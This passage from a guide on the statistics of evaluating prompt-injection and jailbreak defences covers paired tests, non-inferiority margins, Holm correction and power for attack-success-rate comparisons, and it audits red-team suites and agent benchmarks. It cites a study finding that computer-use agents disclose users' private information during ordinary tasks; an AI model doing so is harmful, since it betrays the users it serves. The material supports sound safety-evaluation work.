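| Completing a note | 7.16 (6.72 to 7.63) | 7.57 (7.16 to 8.02) | 0.41 (0.22 to 0.60) |
| Writing a discharge summary | 8.87 (8.17 to 9.63) | 9.39 (8.69 to 10.09) | 0.52 (0.14 to 0.88) |

On both tasks, the separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference excludes zero. For note completion, the interval widths imply a correlation of about 0.9 between the two models' scores. Without pairing, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.2 to 1.0, and it would take about 11 times as many notes to match the paired interval's precision.

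The researchers also report that the difference was positive in 99.7% of resamples for discharge summaries and in all of them for note completion. They write these results as probabilities that the difference exceeds zero, but the figures are proportions of resamples, not Bayesian probabilities that one model is better. The gains are only about half a ROUGE point. A paired interval can detect a very small change, but it doesn't show whether the change matters to users.

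Even a paired comparison provides little evidence when there are very few disagreements. Yue and colleagues also compared the two versions on 82 yes-or-no medical questions at five model sizes. The extra training fixed more answers than it broke at every size, with splits of 9 to 5, 6 to 5, 2 to 0, 4 to 1 and 5 to 3. McNemar's exact p-values for these splits range from 0.38 to 1, so none is good evidence of improvement.

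For fewer than 100 tasks, Arawjo recommends the logit-t interval for paired differences as well as for single means. Differences range from −1 to 1, so a small difference is near the middle of the scale, where the logit-t and ordinary t-intervals are almost the same. A t-interval for the mean difference is therefore a reasonable and simple choice.

### Showing that a defence preserves utility

A test on too few tasks can miss a real loss of utility. With only ten tasks, it would often find no significant loss even if the defence did reduce utility. Papers on defences nevertheless often report "no significant loss of utility" as if it meant that utility was unchanged.

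Suppose a defence lowers mean ROUGE-L by 0.01 on 100 documents, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard error is 0.012, and the 95% t-interval for the change runs from −0.034 to +0.014. The p-value is 0.41, so the loss isn't statistically significant. But the interval includes a loss of 0.03, which could matter.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by presuming that the defence causes an unacceptable loss until there is evidence otherwise. Before the test, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss. The defence passes only if the whole interval for the change lies above the negative of that margin. With a margin of 0.02, the defence in the example fails because its interval extends to −0.034, which is below −0.02. The next table shows that the two questions can have different answers.

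| Interval for the change in ROUGE-L | Significant loss? | Non-inferior with a margin of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.034 to +0.014 | No | Not shown |
| −0.015 to +0.008 | No | Yes |
| −0.018 to −0.004 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.045 to −0.025 | Yes | No, the loss exceeds the margin |

The third defence has a real loss that is small enough to accept. Medical researchers developed this approach for trials of treatments that are cheaper or safer than the standard one and only need to be about as effective. A security defence is similar because its benefit is a lower ASR.

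The evaluator has to set the margin in advance, because after seeing an interval that ends at −0.034 it would be easy to decide that a loss of 0.04 is acceptable. The margin should be based on what users would notice, not on what the sample size can detect. For BERTScore, the evaluator also has to state whether the margin applies to raw or rescaled scores.

The same applies to success rates. On WASP, Meta-SecAlign's defended model completed 22 of 37 tasks, one fewer than the undefended model. Even in the most favourable case, where the two models differed on only one task, the Bonett–Price interval for the loss runs from −6 to 11 percentage points, so the defended model would not meet a 10-point margin.

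Yue and colleagues checked for damage to general abilities on six benchmarks and report that every change was within 3 percentage points. To show non-inferiority, the confidence intervals for the losses would also have to stay within that limit, but the report describes only the observed changes. One model's accuracy on a benchmark of 500 questions fell from 27.8% to 26.2%, a net loss of eight questions. If one version was right and the other wrong on, say, 72 questions, the interval for the loss would run from −1.8 to 5.0 points, well past the 3-point limit.

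*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes an exact one-sided McNemar test, which looks only for losses, to check whether a change that makes a model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the test detected a small loss with a p-value of 0.000017. The paper notes that treating the two models' standard errors as independent would overstate the uncertainty. The test is good at detecting losses, but a high p-value doesn't prove that a defence is harmless.

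### Comparing many defences

Each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive can reach 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with five tests each p-value has to be 0.01 or lower to count as significant.

Holm's correction, which the Swedish statistician Sture Holm published in 1979, is never stricter than Bonferroni and gives the same protection. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/k, 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, up to 0.05. At the first p-value above its threshold, the procedure stops, and that comparison and all later ones count as not significant. In an invented example, five defences are each compared with the undefended system:

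| Defence | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant with Holm? | Significant with Bonferroni? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0100 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0250 | No | No |
| E | 0.040 | 0.0500 | No | No |

Defence E fails even though its p-value is below its own threshold, because the procedure has already stopped at D.

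To see why Holm's correction works, suppose that m of the k defences make no difference. When the procedure first reaches one of them, all m remain to be checked, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m has a p-value that low is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%. The argument doesn't require independent tests, so it holds even when all the defences face the same attacks.

The choice of correction for multiple comparisons would affect one of AutoInject's four comparisons with templates. Three p-values are below 0.0001. The fourth, 0.031, is below Holm's last threshold of 0.05 but above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125.

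Arawjo points out that comparisons on shared items are strongly related, which makes the basic corrections stricter than necessary. For large sets of comparisons, such as the 780 pairs among 40 combinations of eight models and five prompts, he recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which resamples the items to estimate how closely the tests are related and needs at least 30 items. Intervals need a correction too. The Šidák method computes each of five intervals at a confidence level of 0.95^(1/5), or about 99%, so that all five contain their true values about 95% of the time.

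Evaluators can reduce the number of tests by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. Comparing every pair of ten defences takes 45 tests, but comparing each defence with the undefended system takes only ten. If evaluators pick the defence with the lowest measured ASR, that figure will tend to be below the defence's true ASR, because choosing the lowest result favours defences that did well partly by chance. Testing the chosen defence on new attacks removes this bias.

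A claim that one defence both lowers the ASR and preserves utility involves two tests but needs no correction for multiple testing. Both tests must succeed to support the claim, so running two tests instead of one does not make a false claim more likely.

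## How many attacks and benign tasks a comparison needs

The number of trials determines the smallest difference between two defences that a test can reliably detect, and evaluators can calculate this beforehand. Detecting that a defence halves an attack success rate of 20% takes about 200 attacks per defence, while detecting that it halves a rate of 1% takes nearly 5,000.

### Power and the smallest detectable difference

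Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. In an example from the previous section, 20 of 100 attacks succeeded against defence A and 10 of 100 against defence B. If the true rates are 20% and 10% and each defence faces its own set of attacks, a comparison with 100 attacks per defence has a power of only about 52%, so an evaluator who repeated it with new attacks would find no significant difference almost half the time.

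The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. With 100 attacks per defence and a true success rate of 20% against defence A, the true rate against defence B would have to be about 7% or lower for the test to detect the difference with 80% power. A non-significant result would therefore be reasonable evidence against a drop of 13 percentage points or more, but very weak evidence against a drop of 5 points.

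Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises evaluators to set the target difference in advance, as the smallest improvement that would change a decision. Some researchers instead calculate power afterwards from the observed difference. This adds no information, because the calculated power depends only on the p-value. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%.

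### Attacks per defence

With n separate attacks on each defence, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/n). The difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. An estimate falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 80% of the time. For 80% power, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

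n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

The first factor is about 7.85.

```python
from scipy.stats import norm

def attacks_per_defence(p_a, p_b, alpha=0.05, power=0.80):
    z = norm.ppf(1 - alpha / 2) + norm.ppf(power)
    return z**2 * (p_a*(1 - p_a) + p_b*(1 - p_b)) / (p_a - p_b)**2

attacks_per_defence(0.20, 0.10)   # 196.2, so 197 attacks
```

| True rates | Attacks per defence | Expected successes |
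|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 79 | 32 and 16 |
| 20% and 10% | 197 | 39 and 20 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 43 and 22 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |

Detecting a halving of a low rate takes many attacks because the difference shrinks faster than the noise. When both rates fall by half, the variance also falls by about half, but the squared difference falls to a quarter, so n doubles. As the last column shows, the comparison always needs roughly 45 successes against the weaker defence, which take many attacks to collect when successes are rare.

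These numbers are approximate because the formula relies on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable in small samples. Fisher's exact test is conservative and needs roughly 2/(p_A − p_B) more attacks per defence than the formula gives. That is 20 more for comparing success rates of 20% and 10%, and 400 more for comparing 1% and 0.5%.

The assumed rates matter more. Two successes in a pilot of 20 attacks suggest a rate of 10%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 1% to 32%. The number of attacks needed to detect a halving of the rate could then be anywhere from about 110 to 3,800. An evaluator who can't run a larger pilot should plan for a rate near the low end of that interval.

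### The same attacks against both defences

Pairing changes the variance in the formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version for paired scores. For successes and failures it becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

where δ is the difference between the two rates and d is the share of attacks that beat one defence but not the other. The next table applies it to true rates of 20% and 10%.

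| Attacks that beat both | Attacks that beat only one | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 71 |
| 5% | 20% | 150 |
| 2% | 26% | 197 |
| 0% | 30% | 228 |

In the first row, every attack that beats B also beats A. McNemar's exact test needs 78 attacks here instead of 71, because at least six must beat only A before the result can be significant. In the third row, the results for A and B are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of attacks needed.

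With pairing, detecting a halving of the attack success rate takes at most about two-thirds fewer attacks. Distinguishing rates of 1% and 0.5% still takes about 1,560 attacks in the best case.

### An audit of eight evaluation suites

In a July 2026 audit, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculated the statistical power of eight evaluation suites that developers use to support safety claims. She assumed that one model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.5%, then simulated 8,000 comparisons for each suite.

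| Suite | Prompts | Expected harmful outputs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 2.5 and 1.3 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 4 and 2 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 5.2 and 2.6 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 21 and 10.5 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites reached 80% power. That would take 3,679 prompts per model with the one-sided test that Kaur used, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. A two-sided test would reduce AdvBench's power to about 15%. But at a harm rate of 8%, four of the suites were large enough to detect a halving of that rate.

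The harm rates are assumptions, and the suites differ in the calculation only in their number of prompts. The results therefore show what a test of a given size can detect, whatever its quality. XSTest and SafetyBench don't measure attack success, because XSTest contains harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

Kaur also treats the two models' results as separate samples, although both models would normally receive the same prompts. Pairing the results by prompt would still leave AdvBench too small. If the safer model failed only on prompts where the other model also failed, their results would differ on 2.6 prompts on average, and McNemar's exact test needs at least six such prompts to show a significant difference.

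### A power analysis for computer-use agents

Few papers report the smallest difference they could detect, but *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) does. It tests whether 15 agents that operate a user's calendar, messages and other applications disclose private information during ordinary tasks. The scenarios have no attacker, but the same statistics apply to a leak rate as to an ASR. According to its analysis, the main study's 117 scenarios could detect differences as small as 11.7 percentage points at 80% power, and a smaller study with 50 scenarios could detect differences as small as 17.2 points.

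For two separate samples, these figures are too optimistic. They match the formula for comparing one sample with a known rate of 65%, which has no sampling error. If both rates had sampling error, the differences would be about 16 and 23 points. However, the agents all faced the same scenarios, so paired tests could detect smaller differences. The published figures would be about right if two agents had different results on 22% of the scenarios. But the 117 scenarios come from only 28 templates, which reduces the effective sample size. None of this casts doubt on the main result, an 84-point gap between the best and worst agents.

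The smaller study is an example of a power calculation that uses the wrong n. Its agents worked through a live interface and often ran out of steps. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs that got far enough to count (43%), compared with 14% in the main study. The paper reports a power of 99.7% for this comparison, which matches a sample of 50. With 14 runs, the power to detect that difference is only about 57%. Goel and Gurevych do warn about the small number of completed runs.

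### Bounding one defence's rate

Showing that one defence keeps the ASR below a limit takes far fewer trials than showing that it beats another defence. If 299 independent trials produce no successes, the rate is below 1% with one-sided 95% confidence, by the zero-success formula. Seven of the eight suites in Kaur's audit have at least that many prompts. A suite can be large enough to support a claim that harm occurs less than 1% of the time but much too small to show that a new model has halved the rate.

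A good defence can still fail this test. If its true attack success rate is 0.5%, well below the limit, it will block all 299 attacks in only 22% of evaluations. To have an 80% chance of blocking them all, its true rate must be below about 0.075%.

An evaluator can plan a larger test that allows for a few successful attacks. With 628 trials, the evaluator can still conclude that the attack success rate is below 1% if no more than two attacks succeed. A defence with a true rate of 0.5% passes this test 39% of the time. The evaluator has to choose this design in advance.

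### Clean results and very rare harms

Kaur argues that a clean result is strong evidence about common harms and almost none about very rare ones. She compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate of half that. The probability of n clean trials under the first, divided by the probability under the second, is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 would mean that the clean result favours neither hypothesis. With 520 trials, the ratio is about 0.07 when p is 1% and 0.77 when p is 0.1%. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would then give the elevated rate a 7% chance in the first case and 44% in the second.

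| Elevated harm rate | Chance of 520 clean trials | Clean trials to put the rate below this level | Clean trials for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds of an elevated rate when that rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. This conclusion doesn't depend heavily on setting the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate, because the numbers in the last column would fall only by half if the acceptable rate were zero.

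The argument assumes independent trials with a fixed harm rate. Related prompts make it more likely that a test finds no harmful results, so they weaken the evidence further. The fixed-rate assumption matters more, because the rate depends on the attacks and the judge as well as the model. A stronger attack produces harmful output more often, which can make a rare harm frequent enough to detect in a feasible test.

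Kaur illustrates this with an invented attack campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same. But evaluators have to measure those two success rates, for example by testing the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and few do. Each campaign also counts as only one trial, as each search does in *SecPO*.

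### Benign tasks

For a mean utility score, the paired formula uses the standard deviation s of the differences between the two versions' scores:

n = 7.85 × s²/δ²

If s is 0.12, detecting a change of 0.02 in mean ROUGE-L takes about 283 tasks, and detecting a change of 0.01 takes about 1,130. With the 100 documents in the previous section's example, a test would detect a true loss of 0.01 only 13% of the time. Without pairing, detecting a change of 0.02 would take 883 documents per version if each version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.15.

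A non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.02 also needs 283 tasks for 80% power if the defence causes no loss. If the defence causes a loss of 0.01, half the margin, the test needs four times as many. Evaluators who expect a small but acceptable loss should plan for the larger number of tasks.

When utility is the share of tasks completed, the formula for paired successes and failures applies. If a defence changes the outcome on 15% of tasks, a comparison on AgentDojo's 97 tasks could detect a drop in utility of about 11 percentage points. On WASP's 37 tasks, the outcome would change on only five or six, and with five changes McNemar's exact test can't give a significant result even if all five are in the same direction.

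### More prompts or more runs

When new attacks are hard to write, evaluators can run each existing one several times. Miller shows how much this helps by dividing the variance of a mean score into two parts. With n prompts and K runs of each:

variance of the mean = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

Running each prompt more times reduces only the variance within prompts, which comes from the model's randomness. If the prompts' chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the variance would be 1/12 between prompts and 1/6 within them. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs would reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but even unlimited runs could not reduce it by more than two-thirds.

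For a fixed total of nK trials, the variance is lowest when each prompt is run only once (K = 1). A new prompt is therefore at least as useful as another run of an old one, provided it takes no more work to write and comes from the same population.

Extra runs per prompt help more in a paired comparison. They can't reduce the variance of the *difference* between the two systems' chances of success, but this variance is small if both systems tend to succeed on the same prompts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The example's assumptions imply a variance between prompts of 1/12, not the 1/9 it uses, so the corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. Running about 707 questions once each would also make a 6.8-point difference detectable, with 707 trials per model instead of 1,980.

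*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the two kinds of variance for many pairs of models and found that randomness within questions usually contributed more in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a typical unpaired comparison needed an observed difference of 12 points for significance. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

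All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, so the result may not carry over to attacks. A filter and a specially trained model could fail on different attacks, which would leave a large variance that extra runs can't remove. A pilot with several runs per attack can measure both parts of the variance, but the evaluator has to subtract the randomness that remains in each attack's average. With five runs per question, Wang found that skipping this correction gave errors of about 70% in the estimated variances, even with 2,000 questions.

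Lowering the model's temperature to make its answers less random is a poor substitute for more runs. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a temperature of 0 turns every chance into either 0 or 100%. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for a single run stays the same. Wang found nearly the same on a benchmark of programming questions, where lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 changed how much of the variance was within questions and how much was between them, but hardly changed the total. Lowering the temperature also changes the system under test, which matters if users will run it at the higher temperature.

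### Exaggerated differences in small studies

A small study that finds a significant difference usually overestimates it because, as Jarmak explains, unusually large estimates are the most likely to pass the significance threshold. The next table shows this effect for true rates of 20% and 10%, using the normal approximation and separate attacks for each defence.

| Attacks per defence | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average significant difference |
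|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 13.9 points | 18.3 points |
| 100 | 52% | 9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 197 | 80% | 7.0 points | 11.2 points |
| 400 | 98% | 4.9 points | 10.1 points |

If the true difference is 10 percentage points and each defence faces 50 attacks, every significant result in the right direction overstates the difference, and the average one nearly doubles it. The problem is worse at low rates. If two models each receive 520 separate prompts, the smallest difference that is significant under Fisher's test is six harmful outputs against none, or 1.2 percentage points. That is more than twice the real difference when the true rates are 1% and 0.5%.

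Jarmak describes a lead that similarly nearly disappeared in her own work on coding agents, although she had not tested the first result for significance. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks because it was ahead by 0.300 on one of them. When she ran each configuration three more times, the advantage on that task vanished and the overall lead fell to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero.

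This bias can also make later studies too small. An evaluator who uses the 18-point difference from a 50-attack comparison as the target for the next one would plan for about 60 attacks per defence, but detecting the true difference requires 197. Basing the target on the smallest improvement that matters avoids this error.
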